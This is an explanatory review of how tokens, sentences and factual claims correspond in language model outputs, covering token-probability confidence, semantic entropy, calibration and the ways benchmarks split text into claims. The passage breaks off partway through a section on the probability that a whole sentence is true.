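# Tokens, Sentences and Claims in Language Model Outputs: How They Correspond and What This Means for Measuring Confidence

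## Tokens, sentences, claims and confidence

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a probability for each token. Readers, however, would like a measure of how far to trust each claim, meaning each thing the text asserts that can be true or false. Researchers have often tried to derive this measure from token probabilities, since the model already computes them. How well this works depends on how tokens and claims correspond.

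Take an invented biography, of the sort a model might write when someone asks about a little-known person:

> Ilse Marrant moved to Vienna in 1951. She studied botany, chemistry and law there. She did not complete a degree.

If Marrant never studied law and everything else in the biography is true, the biography is mostly right, but one wrong word makes it false as a whole.

### How a model writes

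Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which one tokenizer splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is part of the token that follows it. "Red" and "red" can be different tokens. As a rule of thumb for English, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* equates one token with about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

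Models differ in how they split text into tokens, including numbers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, write that important words such as numbers typically get their own token. But *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the year 2034 splitting into four digits. Marrant's "1951" could be one token or four, depending on the model.

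*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the writing process as a loop. The model turns the tokens it has so far into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of computation to produce the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token. It may always take the most probable one, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities, so that the same question can produce different answers. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again. OpenAI notes that reasoning models also generate tokens in this way that never appear in the answer. The loop never requires the model to mark where a claim begins or ends.

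The probability of a whole text follows from the loop. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Suppose the tokenizer splits 1951 into digits, and that after "moved to Vienna in" the model gives 0.99 to "1", 0.98 to "9", 0.60 to "5" and 0.50 to the last "1". The probability of writing that year at that point is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 0.29. Because no factor can exceed 1, adding tokens can only keep the product level or lower it. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each already bring it down to 0.12, however accurate the text may be. (There are several ways to correct for length or to combine token scores differently.)

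The probability of the chosen token leaves out how the model spread the rest. Token entropy measures that spread over the whole next-token distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "botany, chemistry and" only two tokens have any chance, "law" and "physics". If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), which is the highest value two options allow. At 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.33, and if one option has probability 1 it is zero. So a high value here would point to real doubt about what Marrant studied. The trouble is that the entropy would be exactly as high if the two options were "law" and "jurisprudence", and then the doubt would only be about which word to use.

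### The wording, the claim and the confidence

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94, which overstates the model's uncertainty about the capital because the first two answers state the same fact. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome" instead, the three probabilities would be the same, but each answer would name a different city, so none could be combined and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

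Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The product formula gives the probability of the wording "Paris", which is 0.5. The model's confidence in the claim that Paris is the capital is 0.9, if confidence means the total probability of all the wordings that state the claim. The probability that the claim is true depends on France, not on the model, and is practically 1. The last two quantities can differ greatly. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a model can be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. Such a model might give the wordings of a false claim a total probability of 0.9.

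Besides adding up the probabilities of different wordings, researchers can estimate confidence by asking the model to rate its own answer or by training a small classifier on its internal activations. Shorinwa and colleagues use "confidence" and "uncertainty" mostly interchangeably, but Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. For them, uncertainty is how widely the model's predictions spread, which has no correct value to compare it with, and confidence concerns whether a particular prediction is correct. This narrower usage is more helpful for measurement because one can test confidence against the facts.

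The question of France's capital is an easy case because the entire answer states one claim. The claim that Marrant studied law could appear in a great many biographies, some of which mention her move to Vienna and some of which don't. To get the claim's total probability, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the biographies that state it.

### Entailment, calibration and AUROC

Grouping wordings by meaning requires a test of whether two texts mean the same thing, and the usual test is based on entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first can infer that the second is most likely true. The first contradicts the second if the reader can infer that the second is most likely false. If the reader can infer neither, the relation is neutral. For example, "She studied botany, chemistry and law there" entails "She studied chemistry", contradicts "She never studied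 any science", and is neutral towards "She enjoyed chemistry". An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, assigns these labels automatically.

Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as having the same meaning when each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is needed because "Paris" alone asserts nothing. The method agreed well with their own hand labels for 300 generated answers, matching them in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another, but it can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put these compatible answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

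Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that are true. Of 100 claims that each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be true. If only 60 are, the scores are overconfident.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models are calibrated about meanings as well as about tokens. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, they sampled 50 responses to each question, reduced each response to its final answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematics questions, but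 it made base models underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though only a weak plurality of responses gave it. The results are encouraging evidence that token-by-token training can produce sensible confidence about meanings. However, every question had a single answer to extract, so the experiments don't show whether this holds for a paragraph with six or seven claims.

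The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only ranking. It is the chance that a score ranks a random false item as more doubtful than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a method gives two true claims doubt scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two false claims 0.2 and 0.6. The false claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a false claim and a true one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues compared two scores across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy computed over wordings had an average AUROC of 0.691, and entropy computed over groups of answers with the same meaning averaged 0.790.

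Confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank claims poorly, or the reverse. If 70% of a set of claims are true, a method that gives every claim a confidence of 0.7 has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no claim above another. Halving a set of well-calibrated scores keeps their ranking but makes them too low. Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test uncertainty scores against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures such as AUROC. A high result in one of those papers means that the method sorts answers well, but not that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right.

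### Why score each claim

Suppose a well-calibrated method gives the whole Marrant biography a single confidence score, and the score is low. A careful reader would have to look up the move, the year, the three subjects and the degree, because the score doesn't identify law as the doubtful part. A separate score for each claim would let the reader check the doubtful one first, or let a software system remove it or search for evidence about it. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a long, mostly correct answer may contain one unreliable claim, and that a single score conceals where the doubt arises.

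Scores for the whole text also work less well on long answers. *IUQ* (2026), which proposes a method for long texts, reports that approaches based on token probabilities become less effective as the text grows. Sampling the text again, which works for the capital of France, is harder to interpret for a biography. Farquhar and colleagues found that when a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and profession the next. The variation then reflects the order in which the model presents facts, and the facts themselves may not be in doubt.

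To study the problem, they had the language model GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 factual claims and labelled each one true or false by hand. That is about seven claims per biography. The texts averaged 442 characters, or roughly 110 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so there were some fifteen tokens for every claim. (The count depends on what one treats as a single claim, and researchers disagree about that.)

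Cutting a biography into stretches of fifteen tokens, based on such an average, would not reliably separate its claims, as the Marrant biography shows. The token or tokens for "1951" give the date of her move only in combination with "moved to Vienna". The word "studied" belongs to three claims, one for each subject she studied. The word "not" reverses the meaning of the last sentence but states no fact by itself. The false claim that Ilse Marrant studied law in Vienna takes its verb and subject of study from the second sentence, but her name and the city appear only in the first.

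Any method that computes a claim's confidence from the probabilities of "its" tokens has to assume that specific tokens carry that claim, which may not always be true.

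## What counts as one claim

To score the claims in a text, researchers first have to list them, a step called decomposition. They usually have a language model do this, using written instructions and a few worked examples. The instructions differ because researchers disagree about what to list. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of an atomic claim contentious, and defines one as an indivisible minimal fact that gives a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. Other definitions allow larger units, so the same sentence can contain one claim or five depending on the definition used.

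### Four tests and their conflicts

Most definitions draw on the same four tests. A claim must be capable of being true or false, and splitting it further must serve no purpose. A reader must be able to understand it without the surrounding text, and the source text must entail it.

In the Marrant biography, "She studied law there" fails only the test of being understandable alone, because a reader can't tell who "she" is or where "there" is. Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. Here it produces "Ilse Marrant studied law in Vienna". "Ilse Marrant studied chemistry and law in Vienna" is just as clear, but it splits into two claims. "Ilse Marrant studied law at the University of Vienna" is clear and hard to split, but the biography never mentions a university, so it doesn't entail this claim.

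Passing one test often makes a unit fail another. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, split a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. One of the resulting claims is that Miller has been described as an architect. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the same claim to show how lost context could mislead a fact-checker, who might find a building architect called John Miller and accept the claim on evidence about the wrong man. Restoring the missing words fixes this, but the longer claim also includes the claim that Trump has immigration policies, so one could split it again.

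Adding context can also introduce errors. Rewriting "They will update the policy next year" requires working out who "they" are, and a wrong guess produces a claim that the source doesn't entail. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's proposed extraction method, drops a sentence if the question and the surrounding text don't settle its meaning. This avoids wrong guesses but also discards any clear claims in the same sentence.

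### One sentence under six definitions

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, compare ways of splitting a text with this example:

> As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments.

The sentence has a central claim about the population and two qualifiers, a date and a geographical limit.

Many current methods build on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measures the share of a text's facts that a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, supports. Its unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. For a single response,

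score = (atomic facts that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the response)

and a model's score is the average over its responses, leaving out those in which it declined to answer. Min and colleagues chose a small unit because sentences often mix truth and error. ChatGPT's biographies had 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same assumptions.

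How much information counts as "one piece" remains open. Human annotators revised a language model's lists of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, and these lists have about one fact for every 4.5 words of biography. Farquhar and colleagues' biographies had only one claim for every fifteen tokens, or about eleven words. Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's splitter often repeats a fact and adds a detail each time. For the French sentence, it might list the population, then the population as of 2026, then the population as of 2026 without the overseas departments.

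Wanner and colleagues wanted a more principled stopping point. They took one from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which atomic facts are properties of individuals or relations between them, and from an analysis of sentences that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this analysis, "Ilse Marrant moved to Vienna in 1951" says that there was an event e for which all of the following hold:

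moving(e), agent(e, Marrant), destination(e, Vienna), time(e, 1951)

Each part becomes its own small claim. Splitting the French sentence this way by hand gives about five: France has a population, the population is 64.5 million, the figure is for 2026, the figure leaves out the overseas departments, and France has overseas departments.

The parts of the formula all describe the same event, but writing them as separate sentences can lose that connection. If Marrant moved to Graz in 1951 and to Vienna in 1953, then "Marrant moved to Vienna" and "Marrant moved in 1951" are both true, but "Marrant moved to Vienna in 1951" is false.

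In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) use triples of subject, relation and object instead of short sentences, which they consider hard to define and prone to overlap. Liu and colleagues list three triples for the sentence about France. One is ("France", "has population of", "64.5 million"), and the other two attach the year and the exclusion to that figure.

To test the choice of unit, Hu and colleagues ran seven automatic checkers on 2,100 responses and combined the verdicts for each response into one. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three labels of entailment, contradiction and neutral. Checking sentences scored 5 points higher than checking whole responses. Checking short phrases scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped. Triples scored about 10 points higher than whole responses. This is good evidence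 that smaller units can help a checker, although size alone doesn't explain the result. Triples also lose information, such as dates. Hu and colleagues point out that (Trump, president of, US) was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, instead define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as time and place, so the French sentence contains just one. They argue that some claims cannot be split into smaller ones. One of their examples is the claim that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Norris could have won the title and had the reputation without the title strengthening it, so checking those two facts separately doesn't verify the whole claim.

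Claims of this kind seem to be more common outside biographies. Song and colleagues sampled 200 claims that FActScore had extracted from biographies and 200 that GPT-4 had extracted from its own answers to requests for simple explanations. The biography claims averaged 7 words, with a maximum of 18, and the explanatory ones averaged 12, with a maximum of 25. Explanations contain causes and conditions that biographies rarely need. However, the two sets were extracted with different methods, so some of the difference may come from how a claim was defined rather than from the material.

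Metropolitansky and Larson judge a list of claims by whether the source entails them, whether they cover everything checkable in the source, and whether each has enough context. They don't test whether claims are indivisible. Under their criteria, the French sentence could pass as one claim, or as several if none lost context that could change a fact-checker's verdict. The bare claim that France has a population of 64.5 million might fail that condition. The total for the whole country is higher because people also live in the overseas departments, so the short claim can be false even though the sentence is true.

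TriQua, the newest of these methods, is designed to keep both the small units and the context. It stores the French sentence as one fact with a base triple and two qualifiers. It keeps a "not" inside the triple's relation. The checker receives the whole fact and marks whichever parts are wrong. For scoring, the triple and the two qualifiers count as three separate units.

### What one wrong qualifier costs

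Suppose that the population was 64.5 million in 2024 but not in 2026, that the rest of the sentence is right, and that the checker accepts the figure when no year is attached. In the table, the splits for RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua come from Liu and colleagues, and the other rows come from applying the definitions by hand.

| Definition | Units | Correct units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, adding one detail at a time | 3 | 1 | 33% |
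| Davidson-style | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| RefChecker | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| VeriScore | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claimify's criteria, sentence kept whole | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| TriQua | 3 | 2 | 67% |

The same mistake in the same sentence lowers the score by 20 to 100 percentage points, depending on how the sentence is split into units. FActScore's list and RefChecker's have the same number of units but different scores, because the wrong year appears in two of FActScore's facts and in only one of RefChecker's triples. The score therefore depends on both the number of units and how often they repeat each other's content.

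RefChecker and TriQua would score a different mistake differently. If the population figure was wrong but the year and the exclusion were right, all three RefChecker triples would fail, since each mentions 64.5 million. TriQua counts a unit as wrong only if it contains the words the checker marked as an error. If the checker marked only "64.5 million", the base triple would fail and both qualifiers would still count as correct, for a score of 67%. That score seems too generous, because a correct date for a wrong figure is of little use to a reader.

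### Agreement with human scores

Liu and colleagues compared the three automatic methods with human scores on 157 biographies by ChatGPT. They repeated the comparison with five backbone models (the language models that do the splitting and checking). For each method, the table gives the Pearson correlation with the human scores, the Spearman correlation (which compares only the rankings), and the mean absolute error (the average gap between the automatic and human scores).

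| Backbone model | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.8917 / 0.8789 / 0.0847 | 0.8775 / 0.8579 / 0.0895 | 0.8929 / 0.8725 / 0.0821 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.8938 / 0.8805 / 0.0853 | 0.8871 / 0.8642 / 0.0873 | 0.8983 / 0.8817 / 0.0824 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.9006 / 0.8911 / 0.0875 | 0.8836 / 0.8625 / 0.0883 | 0.8917 / 0.8781 / 0.0845 |
| GLM-5 | 0.9049 / 0.8934 / 0.0899 | 0.8905 / 0.8752 / 0.0892 | 0.9053 / 0.8892 / 0.0806 |
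| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8554 / 0.8534 / 0.1006 | 0.8882 / 0.8685 / 0.0876 | 0.9080 / 0.8949 / 0.0785 |

TriQua has the smallest error with every backbone, but mostly by less than one percentage point. RefChecker ranks the biographies better with three of the five backbones. All the methods do well on biographies, and the choice between them matters less there than one would expect from the French sentence.

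The comparison also favors methods that count claims roughly as FActScore does, because the human score for each biography is the share of FActScore's atomic facts that annotators found to be supported. When Liu and colleagues scored each TriQua fact as a whole, including its qualifiers, the error rose from 0.079–0.085 to 0.092–0.101, depending on the backbone. The bias in the comparison probably explains part of this increase. Human scores based on longer claims might have favored the whole-fact version.

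TriQua also counts identical units only once, because extraction can produce duplicates. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that Ronaldo played for the football club Corinthians and won two trophies there. TriQua may extract one fact for each trophy and attach the club to both, which makes four units for three pieces of information. If Ronaldo had won both trophies but with another club, the score would be 2 out of 4 if the club were counted twice and 2 out of 3 if it were counted once. Counting repeated units raised the error with every backbone, though by less than 0.006.

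### Measuring the quality of a split

If the split affects the score, it makes sense to evaluate the split separately. Wanner and colleagues took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and varied only the method of splitting them into claims. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical parsing, which turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The other methods scored between 33.0% and 35.3%. The methods that produced the most and the fewest claims both scored 33.0%, so splitting more finely doesn't consistently raise or lower the score.

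Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. Their Davidson-style method scored highest, at 42.3, and the coarsest method scored lowest, at 20.0. The measure favors fine splitting by design. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could also raise the score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim. Huang measures whether the claims together cover the original, whether the original entails each one, and how varied they are. Variety is measured as entropy over groups of overlapping claims, so repetition doesn't increase it. But the entropy still rises with the number of distinct claims, from log 3 (1.10) for three to log 5 (1.61) for five, so a splitter can still gain by dividing claims into smaller pieces that don't overlap.

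Finer splitting also creates more opportunities for error. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four methods on a collection of 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

| Method | Claims | Entailed by the source | Checkable information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

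DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, and about one in nine of DnD's claims went beyond the source. VeriScore's claims were nearly all faithful, but they left out much of the checkable information, so its low count reflects omissions as well as larger units. Claimify covered as much as SAFE with just over half as many claims, which suggests that many of SAFE's extra claims added nothing new.

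Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off on 200 GPT-4 answers about subjects such as psychology and virology. According to one of the language models they used as judges, the source entailed 98.5% of TriQua's facts, 97.0% of VeriScore's claims and 92.9% of RefChecker's triples. More of VeriScore's claims could be understood on their own (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua and 91.3% for RefChecker), but some of them contained context that wasn't in the source. VeriScore makes one claim of the French sentence and RefChecker makes three, yet VeriScore extracted about twice as many units as RefChecker from these answers, so one sentence is not enough to predict how finely a method will split other texts.

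### What a sentence presupposes

Sentences also convey things they don't directly state. Someone who says "She stopped teaching" states that a woman doesn't teach now and takes for granted that she once did. Linguists call the second part a presupposition. It usually survives when the sentence is negated. For example, "She didn't stop teaching" also suggests that she had been a teacher.

The entailment test doesn't settle whether "She once taught" belongs on the list. The sentence entails it, but the writer may have meant only to report the change. TriQua instructs the model to extract only what the text states explicitly and to keep verbs such as "began to" intact, so the sentence would probably become a single fact, (she, stopped, teaching). Wanner and colleagues include some presupposed content in their handmade lists, such as the claim that Trump has immigration policies, which they take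 from the sentence about Miller. But they chose not to list the existence of people and things, so they leave out "Trump exists."

Such choices can hide an error. Suppose the woman never taught. As a single claim, "She stopped teaching" is wrong and scores 0%. Split into "She once taught" and "She doesn't teach now", it scores 50%, because the second claim is true. If the splitter keeps only the second claim, the score is 100% and the error goes undetected. The first two methods both reveal the error, but only the two-claim list shows that it is in "She once taught".

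### Whether any count is correct

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that there is no clear point at which to stop splitting a sentence into smaller claims. Their example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", splits naturally into one claim for each state. But one could go on to derive "California has implemented a ban", "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) counts the claims a model produces when it splits a sentence, and likewise notes that there is no correct number to compare this count with.

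The Davidson-style approach stops at single properties and at relations between two individuals, which a defender could call an endpoint, but applying this rule takes a lot of judgment. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy, Wanner and colleagues found 15 claims by hand. They split the date of death into a month, a day and a year, so one of the claims is that Hitchcock died on the 29th day of some month. Their own automatic method kept the date whole and found 8 claims. The rule doesn't determine whether a date is one thing or three, and leaving out claims about existence is a further choice. The argument that no count is correct in itself therefore seems right.

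Some ways of counting claims are still better than others for a given purpose. For fact-checking, Metropolitansky and Larson suggest comparing a claim with a version that contains as much context as possible. They search for evidence on each and treat the missing context as a problem if the verdict changes. For instance, a podcast guest may have supported government regulation in a discussion of electric vehicles. If the extracted claim leaves out electric vehicles, a search might turn up the guest's opposition to regulating AI and lead to the wrong verdict. By contrast, "The court" needs no explanation in a claim about George W. Bush's presidency and the Florida recount, because only one court fits. The test's results depend on the search system, however. Claimify did significantly better than the three other methods with Google, but its lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant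 with Bing.

Whether splitting claims helps depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues gave their main backbone model, Qwen3.5-397B, short claims along with the relevant evidence, it did slightly better by judging each claim whole (an F1 score of 86.2) than by splitting it with TriQua (85.9), VeriScore (83.6) or RefChecker (81.1). TriQua could reject an entire claim because it had judged one part too strictly. Eliav and colleagues raised the average accuracy of four reasoning models by 3.76 percentage points by telling them to split each claim, look for evidence on every part and combine the verdicts. The instruction to look for evidence may account for some of the gain, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

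Almost any reasonable definition of a claim may work for ranking models if the same definition is used for all of them. In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had the highest FActScore with every splitter except the one based on parsing, where it scored below ChatGPT and a much weaker model, Alpaca 65B.

Measuring confidence is more demanding, because the confidence score and the verdict on correctness have to apply to the same unit. Suppose the population figure, the year and the exclusion in sentences like the French one are each right 90% of the time, independently. Then all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A confidence of 0.9 would be well calibrated for each part but too high for the whole sentence.

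## Why tokens and sentences do not line up with claims

Even after researchers agree on a list of claims, they must decide which tokens express each one before they can build claim scores from token probabilities. Sentences are convenient units because simple software can find them, but most sentences contain several claims and some contain none.

### One sentence as a table

The second sentence of the Marrant biography is "She studied botany, chemistry and law there." If the tokenizer treats each word and punctuation mark as one token, the sentence has nine tokens. In the table, a cross means that the token helps express the claim.

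| Token | Marrant studied botany in Vienna | Marrant studied chemistry in Vienna | Marrant studied law in Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | × | × | × |
| studied | × | × | × |
| botany | × | | |
| , | | | |
| chemistry | | × | |
| and | | | |
| law | | | × |
| there | × | × | × |
| . | | | |

The relation between tokens and claims is many-to-many, since a claim can use several tokens and a token can belong to several claims. Each claim here uses four tokens. "She", "studied" and "there" belong to all three claims, while the comma, "and" and the full stop belong to none. Because the claims share tokens, the sentence cannot be split into separate stretches that each contain all the tokens of one claim. In the law claim, four other tokens also separate "studied" from "law".

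In a table for the whole biography, the name "Ilse Marrant" would have a cross in every column, because every claim is about her, and "She" gets its meaning from the name.

The rows are empty partly by convention. If "and" became "or", the sentence would no longer state any of the three claims, only that Marrant studied at least one of the subjects. "And" therefore matters to all three claims, although it names nothing in any of them.

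In *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), trained raters marked more than 45,000 claims in news and Wikipedia articles, each as a set of tokens from one sentence. The sets could overlap and have gaps. For example, one sentence mentions "The Andy Warhol Museum in his hometown, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania", and one of its claims is that Warhol's hometown is Pittsburgh. The tokens for this claim include "Andy Warhol" but not the rest of the museum's name. They also include no verb, because the sentence expresses the claim through the phrase "his hometown" and a comma.

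Three raters marked each sentence, and Chen and colleagues counted two token sets as the same claim if they shared at least 80% of their combined distinct tokens. This rule is strict for short claims. If one rater marks "She studied law there" and another leaves out "there", they share three of four tokens, or 75%, and the sets don't match. If the other rater keeps "there" and adds "and", they share four of five, and the sets match. Under this rule, the raters' lists of claims agreed with an F1 score of only 0.57, where 1 would mean that every claim had a match on the other list.

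For the claims that matched, the raters' agreement about individual tokens had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but it leaves out the claims on which the raters differed most. Even trained people with the same instructions often fill in the table differently. In a separate estimate of human performance, the F1 score was 67% with the 80% rule and 44% when the token sets had to be identical.

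### Which token is false

Testing a confidence score for single tokens requires labelling each token as correct or incorrect. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) use an example to explain why they avoided such labels in *MUCH*, a benchmark of short factual answers by language models. In one answer, the model gives a wrong price, "$1,699", as the four tokens "$", "1", "," and "699". An annotator could mark all four as incorrect because the price as a whole is wrong, or leave out the dollar sign and the comma because they could also appear in the correct price. Dentan and colleagues consider either choice arbitrary.

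Which tokens would have to change to correct an error depends on the correct answer. If a model gives a price as $1,699 and the true price is $1,299, only "699" would have to change. If the true price were $2,699, only "1" would, and if it were €1,699, only the dollar sign. An annotator who knows that the price is wrong, but not what the right price is, can't tell which of these tokens to mark. The answer also depends on the tokenizer. If each digit is its own token, correcting $1,699 to $1,299 changes only the "6".

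The same difficulty arises with words. Dentan and colleagues give annotators the example question "Who was the first Carolingian king?" with an answer that names Clovis, and tell them to mark only "Clovis" as the error. But Clovis belonged to an earlier dynasty, so one could also correct the statement by keeping his name and changing "Carolingian". Only the combination of the name and the description is false. The name counts as the error here because it is the answer to the question. A biography usually answers no such specific question, so an annotator has less basis for choosing which word to mark.

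Researchers who do label tokens need a convention for where an error begins and ends. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) uses the smallest stretch of text that would have to change for the answer to agree with its source. Three annotators marked each answer, and a token counted as false if at least two of them had included it. Suppose the price in an answer is wrong, and one annotator marks "$1,699", another "1,699" and the third "699". The majority vote is then "1,699". Voting always produces a border, but that doesn't mean leaving out the dollar sign was right. The annotators also disagreed about whether an answer contained any error at all. Their kappa on this question was between 0.39 and 0.55, depending on the task, even though the researchers had revised the guidelines after a pilot round.

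*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) measures how much the borders matter. It uses the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual dataset that keeps each annotator's markings instead of merging them. The test set has 154 answers, each with about eleven sets of markings. When two annotators had both marked something but not exactly the same text, one person's marked text lay inside the other's in 22.3% of cases, as "699" lies inside "$1,699".

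They then treated each annotator in turn as an automatic detector and scored that person's markings against the other annotators'. The table gives the results for three measures, and the scores that "699" would receive if the reference were "$1,699".

| Measure | "699" against "$1,699" | One annotator against the majority of the others | One annotator against everything any other marked |
|---|---|---|---|
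| Exact match of spans (F1) | 0 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Shared characters as a fraction of all marked characters | 0.50 | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| Containment in the reference (F1) | 1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The same annotators' markings seem much less consistent under exact matching than under character overlap. Belikova and Rykov propose the containment measure, which gives full credit for marking a smaller part of a false stretch. Its weakness, they show, is that marking a single character in each false stretch earns a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the characters in those stretches on average. They recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

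*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports similar trouble from a team that competed on Mu-SHROOM. Team members labelled the English validation set, and their labels had an average character overlap of only 0.43 with the official ones. The best member reached 0.48, while the team's best automatic system reached 0.57. The system may have scored higher only because it followed the organizers' labelling habits more closely, so the result doesn't show that it was better than people at finding errors. The team suspects that its members lacked the exact reference texts and may have worked from different guidelines, so disagreement over where errors begin and end probably explains only part of the low overlap.

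A detector's score on token labels therefore depends both on how well it finds errors and on how well it guesses where annotators marked each error's start and end. Some benchmarks reduce the problem by labelling whole names and numbers. The price would then get a single label, but annotators would still have to choose whether to mark "Clovis" or "Carolingian" as the error.

### How many claims a sentence contains

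Treating each sentence as one claim avoids having to draw these borders and takes almost no computation. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), which describes a training method, splits answers with standard sentence-splitting software and calls each sentence an atomic fact, because using a large model to find the facts would take a lot of computation. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, start from whole sentences because splitting can distort claims. They check smaller parts only when a sentence has a complex structure.

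We can test the assumption that each sentence contains one claim with annotated datasets. The averages below are the number of claims in each dataset divided by the number of sentences.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Biographies by three language models | 4.2 to 4.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | 4.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | News articles | 3.5 |
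| *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark* | Long answers in Chinese, factual sentences only | 2.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Long answers by language models, sentences with at least one traced claim | 1.2 |

Much of the spread probably comes from how each project defined a claim. Min and colleagues, for example, aimed for very small units. Wang and colleagues' figure is also somewhat low because they lost about 15% of the claims when tracing them back to sentences. Even if all the lost claims belonged to the sentences they kept, the average would be only 1.4. One claim per sentence is a tolerable approximation for their data, but it fails badly for Chen and colleagues' articles, in which about 90% of the sentences that conveyed any information contained more than one claim.

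Having several claims in one sentence causes problems mainly when some are right and others are wrong. Chen and colleagues studied a similar question by comparing each sentence with another document about the same person or event. The other document supported at least part of the sentence in 46% of cases, but in 74% of those cases it supported only part. It therefore fully supported only about 12% of sentences. These figures measure agreement between two documents, not truth, but they show how often a single verdict on a sentence would hide a mixed result.

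### The chance that a whole sentence is true

If a sentence contains n claims, each is true with probability p, and the claims are independent, then

P(whole sentence true) = pⁿ

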